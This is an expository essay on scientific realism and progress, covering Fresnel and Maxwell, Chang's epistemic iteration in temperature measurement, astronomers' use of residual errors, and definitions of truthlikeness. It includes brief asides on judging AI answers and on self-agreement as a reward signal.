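Fresnel thought that these were movements of the ether. The ether on one side of the surface had to move together with the ether on the other side, so

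I + R = X

He also assumed that no energy is lost. He supposed that the ether is equally stiff in air and in glass but denser in glass, which gives

n₁ cos i (I² − R²) = n₂ cos r X²

where n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indices of air and glass, which measure how much each slows light. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

n₁ cos i (I − R) = n₂ cos r X

Combining this with the first equation and the ordinary law of refraction, n₁ sin i = n₂ sin r, gives Fresnel's result:

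R / I = −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

In Maxwell's theory, I, R and X are strengths of an electric field. The first equation now means that the electric field along the surface is the same on both sides, and the equation that came from the division means that the same is true of the magnetic field. The rest of the algebra doesn't change, so the answer is the same. If light hits ordinary glass at 45 degrees, both theories predict that the glass will reflect about 9% of the energy in this kind of vibration.

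| | Fresnel | Maxwell | Physics after Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for reflection | as above | same | same |
| Direction of vibration | across the ray | same | same |
| What vibrates | particles of ether | electric and magnetic fields | electric and magnetic fields |
| Medium | elastic ether | ether | none |

Physicists gave up the ether in stages. Maxwell dropped Fresnel's account of what vibrates but still believed in an ether that carried the fields. Physicists abandoned that ether too after Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity did without it.

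This is good evidence that a false theory can contain exact and lasting knowledge. But much else was lost. Laudan points out that ether physicists had laws about the ether's density, fine structure, and interaction with matter. Modern physics has no ether, so it can't preserve those laws even as approximations. He adds that scientists have often accepted new theories without asking whether these preserved the old mechanisms, and that nobody rejected the wave theory of light for failing to preserve the particle theory's mechanisms.

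Structural realism also has a logical problem, which the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. Suppose we claim only that there are some things, related in some way, that fit the equations. If the theory's observable predictions are right and the world contains enough things, we can always group them so that the claim is true, so it adds almost nothing to the predictions. To avoid this, a structural realist has to say something about which relations are real, and so claim to know more than structure.

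### Picking the survivors afterwards

The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2003) thinks these defences by Psillos, Worrall and others are too easy, and calls them "Pyrrhic victories". He later argued that realists use today's theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it succeed, so it is no surprise when the two lists match.

Psillos replies that one can identify the sources of an old theory's success without knowing what replaced it. Before Einstein, astronomers knew that Newton's law of gravity, applied to the pull of the other planets, explained most of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. Einstein then required his own theory to yield that law as an approximation, and explained the small remainder.

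The ether is a harder case for Psillos. Laudan reports that Maxwell considered it better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. If one of the best physicists of his century could be so confident about a part that later disappeared, we should be cautious about saying which parts of our own theories will last. Psillos may be right that Fresnel's success never depended on the ether, but that is much easier to see now that we can derive the equations without the ether.

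### Alternatives nobody had thought of

Stanford's own argument, in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, is about scientists more than theories. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. In the seminar notes *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, Konstantinou (2022) traces the worry to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether we could ever dare to say "that no other hypothesis is imaginable". Bas van Fraassen similarly warned that the best available theory may be only the best of a "bad lot".

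Stanford adds historical evidence that this has happened. According to Votsis's review of the book, Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their own time supported about equally well. One of his examples is Darwin's theory of heredity, which held that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parents and children might be alike because both developed from the same inherited material, so he never compared that idea with his own. Stanford concludes that our best theories of things we can't observe probably also have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

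Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, regards this as combining two older challenges: that the evidence may fit more than one theory, and that successful theories have often turned out to be false. If so, realists can reuse their earlier replies. Psillos makes this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a theory's unknown successor will keep much of its content, as Maxwell kept Fresnel's equations, then learning that the successor exists is less alarming.

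Stanford's argument seriously weakens the claim that a winning theory is probably true. It does less to weaken the claim that the winner is closer to the truth than the theories it beat, which is all that Mizrahi's relative realism claims. Stanford's history is also encouraging, because someone eventually thought of the missing alternatives, and scientists then preferred them. A loop can move past a false result if new candidates keep arriving and its judges can recognise a better one.

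### What a record of winners can show

Any process that discards failures will end up with successes, whether or not it finds the truth. Suppose 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, and we eliminate everyone who makes a mistake. On average, one person will be left with a perfect record. Selection explains that record, so it gives us no reason to trust the person's next guess. If the same person then guessed ten more tosses correctly, luck would be a poor explanation, because the chance of doing so is 1 in 1,024.

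Scientific theories also have to survive selection, so passing the tests that selected them is weak evidence that they have something right. Passing new kinds of test is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't reveal which part of a theory is right, as the bright spot in Fresnel's shadow shows. A history of selected theories going on to pass new kinds of test therefore supports Putnam against the view that selection alone explains their success, but only for parts of theories, not whole ones.

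We call the caloric and ether theories on Laudan's list false because we trust the theories that replaced them. Someone who uses the list to argue that later verdicts are no better than earlier ones therefore removes the reason for calling the theories on it false. Psillos reads Laudan more charitably, as assuming for the sake of argument that current theories are roughly true and then showing that their successful predecessors were not. On that reading, the list counts against inferring truth from success, but not against the claim that the replacements were improvements.

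The list also can't include false theories that scientists still accept, because every theory on it lost to a later one. If science were locked in to a false theory, that theory would still be in the textbooks, and a historian would count it as a success. The historical record therefore can't show how many false theories scientists still accept, though it can show that they have abandoned many, some after a century or more.

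## The case that inquiry can raise its own standards

The loop that stopped at 7 was stuck because its judge's preference never changed. Scientists can change their standards, and some philosophers think this lets inquiry improve from a poor start without an oracle. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, developed this view in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. He asks how scientists came to trust thermometers when nobody had a correct one to check them against.

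Chang's answer is a process he calls "epistemic iteration", in which scientists investigate using a standard they know may be faulty, then use the results to correct the standard. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, mentions his comparison with a scratched pair of glasses, through which he can still see well enough to notice the scratches.

People first judged temperature by touch. Then they noticed that the liquid in a narrow glass tube rises when things feel warmer, and they trusted these "thermoscopes" because the readings mostly matched their sensations. In the HPS Podcast interview *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang describes an old experiment in which a person holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in the same bucket of lukewarm water. The water feels cold to one hand and warm to the other, while a thermoscope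 gives a single reading. Scientists decided to believe the thermoscope, although they had first trusted it because it agreed with touch. They could do this without knowing the temperature of the water, because the two hands contradicted each other.

### A circle in the measurement of temperature

A thermoscope shows which of two things is warmer, but not by how much. To get numbers, scientists marked the liquid's height at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between the marks into equal parts.

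Granados Mateo reports in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that even the best thermometers of the 1770s differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in where they marked the boiling point of water. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, and could then heat the water to 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Scientists eventually used steam at normal atmospheric pressure to set the boiling-point mark, because it was a more reliable standard than the water.

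Dividing the distance into equal parts raised a harder problem, because it assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount with every degree. To check this, scientists could plot the liquid's volume against its temperature and look for a straight line, but they would need a thermometer that already reads correctly. A good theory of heat could predict how liquids expand, but testing it would also require a reliable thermometer.

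The choice of liquid made a large difference. The thermometers below agree at both marks but not between them.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

De Luc tried to find the right liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. On his scale water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so he calculated that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should give a mixture at 40. In that mixture a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2. Mercury came closest, and De Luc concluded that nature had given it to us for making thermometers.

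De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. Others used the caloric theory of heat to dispute this. John Dalton's version of the theory implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder. De Luc's test could therefore persuade only people who already shared his view of heat.

### Regnault's test

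In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers with almost no theory of heat. He reasoned that thermometers of one type must at least agree with one another, so he varied how he made them and compared their readings.

Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures. The NYU notes reproduce Regnault's results, in which a mercury thermometer in a crystal tube read 360.5 degrees and one in ordinary glass read 354 when his air thermometer read 350. Air thermometers, which work by the pressure of trapped air, did much better. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities and heated them to about 340 degrees, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees.

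The test can eliminate candidates because a body has only one temperature at a time. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one is wrong, and "use mercury" is not a good enough rule for measuring temperature. Chang calls the underlying assumption the principle of single value. He thinks neither logic nor experience can prove it, but that we couldn't accept a quantity as real if it violated the principle.

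Regnault even used a mercury thermometer inside his air thermometer, to measure the temperature of the air in some thin tubes. This circularity did little harm because the tubes held so little air that a small error in their temperature hardly affected the result, and because mercury and air thermometers agreed fairly well at low temperatures. He could therefore use a faulty instrument to help build a better one.

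But agreement among air thermometers doesn't show that air expands evenly. If someone replaced every reading *t* with *t*²/100, freezing water would still be at 0 and boiling water at 100, but the old 50 would become 25. Any two air thermometers that had agreed would still agree. Regnault's test is good at detecting faults that vary from one instrument to another, but it can't detect a fault that every instrument of the type shares.

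The test also might not have singled out one type of thermometer, since several types could have passed it while disagreeing with one another, or every type could have failed. Regnault found that a thermometer filled with a different gas read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320 degrees, so he couldn't treat all gases as interchangeable.

Agreement between different types of instrument is better evidence than agreement between instruments of the same type, because different methods will probably err in different ways, as Peirce argued about samples. Granados Mateo describes how the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical device made of bismuth and copper, and alcohol thermometers. They all gave about −40°C, close to the modern value of −38.8°C. Any of these instruments could have been wrong, but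 three unrelated faults were unlikely to produce the same wrong figure.

Sometimes scientists had little to go on except agreement between methods. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang, as quoted by NYU, says the critics' standards were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and "their main strength was in their agreement with each other".

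### Tying Kelvin's scale to real gases

In his 1848 paper *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale*, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, accepted that experimenters already had as complete a practical solution to measuring temperature as anyone could want. But they had defined temperature by the behaviour of air, and he wanted to define it by a general law so that the scale wouldn't depend on any particular substance.

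He found one in the theory of heat engines. An engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work, and gives out the rest to something colder. In Thomson's 1854 definition, if a perfect engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, then

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

An engine that takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300 could be working between 400 and 300 degrees above absolute zero. The definition is the same whether the engine contains air, steam or anything else.

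Nobody can build a perfect engine, because it would have no friction and waste no heat. But a thermometer containing an "ideal" gas would give the same temperatures as the engine, so Thomson and James Joule measured how far real gases depart from the ideal. They forced gas through a narrow opening, where an ideal gas would stay at the same temperature and a real one cools slightly. They used the amount of cooling to calculate corrections for an air thermometer. The NYU notes give corrections of about 0.04 degrees at 40°C and 0.41 degrees at 300°C.

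Joule and Thomson had a circle of their own, since they measured the cooling with the kind of thermometer they were trying to correct. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier later showed how to deal with this by repeating the correction. They wrote the law for a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, and φ is a small number that measures the gas's departure from the ideal. At normal pressure, the experiments gave

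φ = 0.001173 × (T₀ / T)³

where T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice, which they took to be about 273.7 degrees. The formula for φ contains T, the very temperature that scientists want to find. They can start by using the uncorrected reading in its place.

Suppose the uncorrected reading is 300 degrees above absolute zero. Then φ is about 0.00089, and dividing 300 by 1 − φ gives a corrected temperature of 300.267 degrees. If we keep R fixed, put this new value into the formula for φ and repeat the calculation, the answer changes by 0.0007 degrees. The starting error has little effect on the result because a small error in T barely changes φ.

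Repeated correction doesn't always converge. Chang borrowed the idea of iteration from mathematics, where Newton's method starts with a guess at the solution of an equation and repeatedly applies the same rule to improve it. For x³ − 2x + 2 = 0, a first guess of −2 leads to −1.8 and then −1.77, which is very near the solution. A first guess of 0 leads to 1, then back to 0, and the guesses alternate forever. Physicists therefore had to check that the corrections for each gas kept shrinking and that thermometers filled with different gases ended up agreeing.

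Scientists also lack a fixed rule like Newton's for getting from one stage to the next. Chang admits in The HPS Podcast interview that he has left this part of his account vague. He also says that some starting points lead nowhere, as when alchemists tried to make gold, and that inquirers then have to start again elsewhere.

### What astronomers learned from leftover errors

Astronomers also used a standard to find out what it had left out. The philosopher George Smith argues in *Closing the Loop* that they tested Newton's theory of gravity this way for two centuries. They calculated each planet's orbit as if they knew every force acting on it, and the result nearly always differed slightly from what they observed. They looked for a pattern in the difference and a missing cause that would explain it, rather than concluding that his theory was wrong. Then they added the cause to the calculation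 and compared again, usually finding a smaller difference that the larger one had hidden.

Smith argues that a proposed cause must have other effects that astronomers can check. Otherwise, they could easily protect the theory from any evidence by proposing an unseen planet. Repeated failure to find such a cause counts against the theory.

The famous success came from studying Uranus. By the mid-1840s it was about 120 arcseconds from its calculated position (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Jupiter and Saturn disturb Uranus by more than this, so astronomers could see the pattern in the discrepancy only after allowing for them. Urbain Leverrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Its pull also explained small disturbances of Saturn that nobody had noticed before. Leverrier and Adams were partly lucky.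 Their figures for Neptune's mass and orbit were badly wrong, and they got its position right mainly because Uranus had passed it in 1821, during the period the observations covered.

Mercury looked like a similar case. Its orbit turns by about 575 arcseconds a century, and the pull of the other planets explains about 532 of these, which leaves 43. Leverrier announced the discrepancy in 1859, and astronomers proposed explanations including a planet called Vulcan inside Mercury's orbit. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb rejected all the likely causes he examined, many because they would have disturbed the other inner planets.

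Newcomb still had to publish tables that predicted where Mercury would be, so he assumed that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.0000001612 instead of 2. This gave almost exactly the missing 43 arcseconds. By 1903 the moon's motion had ruled out a change that large. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the missing amount without such an adjustment. The theory could have failed to do so, since an earlier version had given only 18 arcseconds.

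Later measurements of the other planets show the difference between explaining the discrepancy and patching it. Smith gives these figures for the motion that Newton's theory leaves unexplained, in arcseconds per century:

| Planet | Measured | Einstein's theory | Newcomb's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.1 ± 0.5 | 43.0 | 43.4 |
| Venus | 8.4 ± 4.8 | 8.6 | 17.0 |
| Earth | 5.0 ± 1.2 | 3.8 | 10.5 |
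| Mars | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.6 |

Newcomb's change fits Mercury as well as Einstein's theory does, because Newcomb chose it to fit, but it is far off for the other three planets.

Astronomers responded to Uranus and Mercury in the same way, and they could not tell from the two discrepancies which one would overturn Newton. Smith quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that no single disagreement between theory and experiment "stands up and waves a flag". Some disagreements turn out not to be real. Astronomers spent years looking for another planet to explain further irregularities in Uranus's motion, until Myles Standish showed in 1993 that these disappeared with a better figure for Neptune's mass and an adjusted orbit for Uranus.

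Einstein's explanation came 56 years after Leverrier's announcement. Until then, astronomers could show that something was wrong with their standard, but they couldn't replace it because no one had thought of a better one. Leftover errors help meet Laudan's demand that a method expose false hypotheses. They are less help in finding a new theory, although in Neptune's case observers used them to work out where to point a telescope.

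Smith thinks the most secure knowledge from this work is about which features of the solar system affect the planets' motions, and by how much. Neptune still disturbs Uranus in Einstein's theory, and the other planets still account for about 532 arcseconds of Mercury's movement. But he also says the evidence for Newton was misleading in one respect, because all of it came from places where gravity is weak, and astronomers could not have known then that this made their sample unrepresentative.

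### When every instrument shares a fault

Repeated correction can remove one error and leave another untouched. Chang's example is an experiment in which Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel warmed or cooled the mixture. Suppose the liquids alone would settle at 60 degrees, but a vessel that starts at 50 brings the mixture down to 58. Chang's remedy is to repeat the experiment with the vessel starting at 58. If the vessel has the same relative effect each time, the next two results are 59.6 and 59.92. The experimenter gets steadily closer to 60 without knowing that 60 is the answer.

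Suppose the thermometer always reads 2 degrees too high. The experimenter will see 60, 61.6 and 61.92, and the results will settle just as smoothly on 62. More rounds won't correct the error, and neither will more thermometers with the same fault.

Astronomers had a fault like this in their clock. They told time by the earth's rotation, so if the earth turned unevenly, every observatory's clock would be wrong in the same way. In 1919 Ernest Brown completed a theory of the moon's motion that included more than 1,400 separate effects of gravity, but he had to add a term with no known cause. Without it, the moon's calculated position was off by up to 15 arcseconds, in a pattern that rose and fell over about 225 years.

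In 1939 the British astronomer Harold Spencer Jones worked out why the moon strayed from its predicted positions. An unknown force acting on the moon would not produce the same pattern in Mercury's motion. But an error in the clock, which was the earth's rotation, would make everything in the sky seem to run ahead or behind, and faster bodies would be out of place by more. Mercury covers about a third as many degrees a day as the moon, and Spencer Jones found the same pattern in its motion at about a third of the size. The sun and Venus fitted too. In 1950 astronomers stopped using the earth's rotation as their standard of time, and they later adopted atomic clocks.

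Comparing observatories could not have exposed this fault. Spencer Jones found it because it affected different bodies by different amounts, and because astronomers had already accounted for enough other effects to see it. The thermometer that reads 2 degrees high leaves no such trace in Fahrenheit's experiment, so the experimenter would need a different kind of instrument to find the error.

### Toward truth, or only toward agreement?

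Chang does not say that epistemic iteration leads to the truth. He argues that scientists can't use truth as a criterion, because they have no separate access to it. If they want to assess progress, then, it "cannot mean closer approach to the truth". By progress he means improvement in qualities that scientists value, such as consistency, precision and explanatory power. When a group of psychiatrists worried that their diagnostic categories might settle somewhere stable but not ideal, he told them that a stable place is still worth something. Some scientific realists have replied that stability isn't enough, and they have a point, because a loop that stops at 7 is stable too.

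But Chang's argument shows only that scientists can't measure their distance from the truth directly. They could still be getting closer to it. Someone who draws balls from Peirce's urn never sees the true share of white balls either, yet their estimates approach it.

The philosopher Alistair Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts Chang's history but thinks we learn about the world itself from good measurements. One of his examples is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole, which is a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid, and Robert Millikan from the electric charge on drops of oil. They made different assumptions, but their results were close. The early methods often agreed only on the order of magnitude, but by 2014 physicists knew the number to at least nine significant figures.

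Isaac thinks numbers make this kind of agreement hard to fake. Biologists can redraw the category of rodents if an unusual animal doesn't fit it, but physicists can't redefine the distance between 301 and 306 if two thermometers in the same bath give those readings. They have to find a procedure that brings the readings together, and none will work unless nature is stable at that point. He concludes that successful measurements reveal "fixed points", such as the boiling point of water and the freezing point of oxygen, which will survive even if our theory of temperature changes completely.

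Isaac argues persuasively that the fixed points are independent of theory, but less persuasively that the distances between them are. Replacing *t* with *t*²/100 would leave every fixed point as stable as before but change the distances. Scientists prefer Kelvin's scale to the squared one because of a theory about heat and work, so the distances depend on that theory. Different methods may also share a bias, and physicists have sometimes agreed for years on a wrong value for a constant.

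Isaac also discusses the world's official time, which laboratories compute as a weighted average of many atomic clocks. A clock gets more weight if it has agreed well with past averages. The philosopher Eran Tal concludes that the system's success is primarily evidence about the stability of the clocks rather than about a regularity in nature. Isaac replies that laboratories also check the clocks against caesium atoms, whose behaviour physicists have measured in many independent ways. Without these checks, the average could slowly go wrong while the clocks with the most weight continued to agree with it, which is also a risk when an AI model is rewarded for agreeing with itself.

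## Whether one false theory can be closer to the truth than another

Defenders of scientific progress seldom claim that current theories are wholly true. Newton-Smith and Mizrahi claimed only that winning theories are closer to the truth than the theories they beat. If both theories are false, this can be right only if some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others. This was easy to see in the loop that went from 2 to 5 to 6, because the guesses and the right answer were all numbers. A scientific theory combines many claims of different kinds, so it is much less clear how to measure its distance from the truth.

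The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) compares two false beliefs about the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. Someone who thinks there are nine is wrong, but much less wrong than someone who thinks there are nine billion. People who believe that science aims at truth and has made progress toward it, but that its theories have probably all been false, need to be able to say that some false theories are closer to the truth than others.

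### Popper's definition and why it fails

Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to learn by refuting their theories, made the first serious attempt to define truthlikeness in 1963. He started from a theory's logical consequences, some of which are true even when the theory is false. For example, the false theory "There are nine planets" implies that there are more than five, which is true, and that the number is odd, which is false.

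On Popper's definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and no false ones that B lacks, and A either has a true consequence that B lacks or lacks a false one that B has. The definition works well for true theories. If one true theory implies another and is more informative, it counts as closer to the truth, and the whole truth counts as closest.

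In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*, give the proof in two halves. Suppose, for example, that the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Forecast A is "cold, rainy and windy", and forecast B is "cold, dry and still". Both are false, but A seems much closer to the truth.

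Suppose first that A has a true consequence, *a*, that B lacks. Because A is false, it also has some false consequence, *f*. A then implies "*a* and *f*", which is false because *f* is. B can't imply this, because it would then also imply *a*. So A also has a false consequence that B lacks. In the example, A gains the truth "it is rainy" but also the falsehood "it is cold and rainy".

Now suppose that B has a false consequence, *g*, that A lacks, and let *f* again be a false consequence of A. The sentence "if *f*, then *g*" is true, because logicians count such a sentence as true whenever its first part is false. B implies this sentence because B implies *g*. A can't imply it, because A implies *f* and would then imply *g* too. B therefore has a true consequence that A lacks. In the example, A lacks the false consequence "it is dry", but it also lacks the true consequence "if it is cold,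 then it is dry".

Each gain brings a loss that Popper's definition forbids, so by that definition A can't be closer to the truth than B. Counting consequences doesn't help either, because every complete but false forecast of these three features has 64 true consequences and 64 false ones, if we treat logically equivalent sentences as one.

Popper considered comparing theories by their true consequences alone. By that measure, a false theory would count as closer to the truth whenever someone added a claim it didn't already imply. For example, "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

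The form of Popper's definition may still be sound. *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude* (Fine, 2019) defends it as a Pareto criterion, which ranks one candidate above another if the first is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Such a rule is useful only after someone has chosen the respects. *Verisimilitude and Belief Change for Conjunctive Theories* (Cevolani, Crupi and Festa, 2011) keeps Popper's form but compares only basic claims, such as "it is rainy", and ignores compounds such as "if it is cold, then it is dry". Both forecasts are then wrong about the temperature, but A is right about the rain and the wind, so A counts as closer to the truth.

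### Counting errors

Tichý and the philosopher Risto Hilpinen proposed measuring how closely the world a theory describes resembles the real one. Tichý counted the features that a forecast gets wrong. If the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" has one error, "cold, dry and windy" has two, and "cold, dry and still" has three.

For forecasts that leave some features open, Tichý and Graham Oddie averaged the number of errors over all the kinds of weather the forecast allows. "It is either hot or not hot" allows all eight kinds, so its average is 1.5 errors. "Cold, rainy and windy" has only one error, so it is closer to the truth than this empty statement, even though the empty statement is true. On Popper's definition, no false statement could be closer to the truth than a true one, even an empty one.

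Averaging isn't the only option. Niiniluoto, in *Belief Revision and Truthlikeness*, measures a theory's distance from the truth as

γ · (distance of the nearest possibility it allows) + γ′ · (sum of the distances of all the possibilities it allows ÷ sum for all possibilities)

where γ and γ′ are weights that the user chooses. The first part measures how nearly the theory is true, and the second penalises it for leaving bad possibilities open.

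The two measures can disagree even about true theories. Suppose someone who thinks there are 8, 9 or 20 planets rules out 9. On Niiniluoto's measure this is an improvement, because the belief is still true and now allows fewer wrong answers. But the average distance from 8 rises from about 4.3 to 6, because 9 is close to 8 and the remaining wrong answer, 20, is far from it. In a 2020 abstract on PhilArchive, Niiniluoto wrote that there is fairly wide agreement about how to rank theories made of claims joined by "and". The main approaches differ most over false theories that offer alternatives joined by "or".

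### Miller's other weather words

Miller had a more damaging objection, which applies even to complete forecasts. He introduced two new words for the weather. It is "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or else cold and dry, so that it is hot if and only if it is rainy. It is "Arizonan" if it is hot if and only if it is windy. The true weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The three false forecasts look like this:

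| Forecast in ordinary words | Errors | The same forecast in Miller's words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Miller's change of words reverses the order of the forecasts, so the best becomes the worst. Squaring positive thermometer readings, by contrast, changes the distances between them but keeps their order. The reversal matters because a comparative judgment gives only an order.

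Logic alone gives no reason to prefer our vocabulary to Miller's, or his to ours. His words might seem artificial because he built them out of ordinary ones, but someone who grew up with his words could say the same about ours, since they would define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan". Scientists also have a choice of basic terms. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can formulate classical mechanics using either mass and position or mass and momentum.

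### Three replies to Miller

Tichý denied that the two columns contain the same forecasts. In ordinary words, the true weather and "cold, rainy and windy" are neighbours because they differ in only one feature, but their supposed translations into Miller's words differ in all three. Tichý thought that a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities are next to it, so sentences with different neighbours can't mean the same thing. If that is right, Miller has ranked two different sets of theories, and no ranking has been reversed. If "Minnesotan" is just an abbreviation added to ordinary English, we should replace it with the ordinary words before counting errors.

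In *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, Raclavský defends a version of this reply. He argues that truthlikeness depends on a system of concepts as a measured length depends on a unit. But the analogy doesn't account for the troubling part of Miller's example, which is that changing the vocabulary reverses which of two forecasts is better. Changing from metres to yards changes the numbers but not which of two tables is longer.

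Tichý's reply also has an unwelcome consequence, which Oddie and Cevolani acknowledge in the encyclopedia article. Two groups of forecasters could live through the same weather and respond to it in corresponding ways, yet one group would end up close to the truth and the other far from it. Oddie and Cevolani write that to avoid this, a realist has to hold that some sets of concepts really are better than others because they "carve reality at the joints", and suggest that realists need not be reluctant to say so.

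This second reply requires privileged properties, and we have to find out which they are. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that developed science gives us our best guess. But a judge may need to know the right properties before making even a simple comparison. Suppose a judge learns only that it is rainy. If heat, rain and wind are the features that count, the judge can conclude that "cold, rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", whatever the rest of the weather is like. If Miller's features count, the judge can't conclude this. Using science to choose the properties by which we assess science is circular, though perhaps no more so than using a mercury thermometer to help build a better one.

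Niiniluoto, in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, rejects the idea that nature has one correct vocabulary. He proposes comparing two theories as answers to the same question, in a set of concepts rich enough to express both. The target is the complete true answer in those concepts. This is partly a reply to Kuhn, who doubted that we should measure progress by the distance to one full and final account of nature. The numbers 5 and 10 are both infinitely far from infinity, but 10 is closer to 100. Likewise, one theory can be closer than another to the complete true answer in the shared concepts, even if a final account of nature is infinitely far off or doesn't exist.

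Even with a shared vocabulary, someone has to decide which features matter. If we combine Miller's words with the ordinary ones and count errors over all five features, each of the three forecasts has three errors. As with Popper's definition, counting too much produces a tie. The purpose of the question may settle which features to count. A farmer who wants to know whether to water the crops has a good reason to count rain and no reason to count whether the weather is Minnesotan. But people with different purposes could then rank the same theories in opposite orders without either group making a mistake.

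### When a true belief makes a theory worse

Even when judges agree on what to count, adding a truth to a false theory may not bring it closer to the truth. Suppose someone believes that there are either 7 or 100 planets, and then learns that there are more than 7. The new information is true, but combined with the old belief it implies that there are 100. The old belief also allowed 7, which is close to the actual number, 8.

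Niiniluoto shows that learning a truth can also take a theory farther from the truth when the new information contradicts the theory. In one of his examples, from when astronomers still counted nine planets, someone believes there are 19 and learns that there are either 9 or 20. Under the common rule of changing beliefs as little as possible, this person switches to 20, which is farther from 9 than 19 was. Adding a truth to a theory that is already true never takes it farther from the truth on Niiniluoto's measure, but it can on the average measure, as it did when 9 was removed from "8, 9 or 20".

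Some theories consist of separate basic claims joined by "and", such as "cold and rainy". Cevolani and colleagues found that adding a true claim of this kind to such a theory, or using one to replace a claim that it contradicts, always brings the theory closer to the truth, unless the theory already contained the information. Completely false information always takes it farther away. This is because changing one claim leaves the others alone, whereas in "7 or 100", ruling out one number commits the believer to the other.

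Partly true information can still do harm. Cevolani and colleagues give a theory the score

(number of true claims − φ × number of false claims) / number of features

where φ, a positive number, is the weight of an error relative to a truth. Take φ to be 1, and suppose a forecaster who already believes that it is hot and rainy hears from a colleague that it is hot, rainy and still. The colleague is right about two features out of three. But the forecaster already knew those two, and the only new claim is false, so accepting the report lowers the forecaster's score from 2/3 to 1/3. What matters is whether the part that is new, or that contradicts the old theory, is closer to the truth.

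These findings limit what external checks can do for a comparison loop. Even if every experiment gave a true result, a community that added those results to a false theory could move away from the truth for a while. The risk is greatest when the theory's claims depend on one another, as they often do in science.

### What a judge has to decide first

A judge who wants "better" to mean "truer" has to decide which question the candidates are answering and which features of the answer count. Those decisions are sometimes enough to rank two false answers. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy, and the features that count are temperature, rain and wind. Then "cold, rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry and still", whatever weight each feature has, because both are wrong about the temperature but only the first is right about the rain and wind.

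Often the judge must also decide how bad an error is compared with saying nothing. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster says only that it is hot, and another says that it is hot, rainy and still. If φ, the weight given to errors, is 1, both score 1/3. If φ is 1/2, the bolder forecaster scores 1/2 and the cautious one 1/3. If φ is 2, the bolder one scores 0 and the cautious one still scores 1/3. People comparing two AI answers face the same choice when one answer is short and correct and the other is fuller but includes a mistake. Two judges could disagree about which is better even if both know all the facts and care only about truth.

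Judges who don't know the truth can still estimate which theory is closer to it. Niiniluoto proposes working out how close a theory would be if each possible answer were the right one, then averaging the results, with more weight on the answers that the evidence makes more probable. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that there are 8 planets and a 40% chance that there are 10. This judge is certain that "nine" and "twelve" are both false, but has good reason to prefer "nine", because it would be off by 1 in either case, while "twelve" would be off by 3.2 on average.

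The estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities behind it, and Niiniluoto distinguishes real progress from progress that seems real on the evidence so far. A judge wrongly convinced that there are seven planets will count a change from "eight" to "seven" as a step toward the truth.

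## Whether judges can rank reliably from a false starting point

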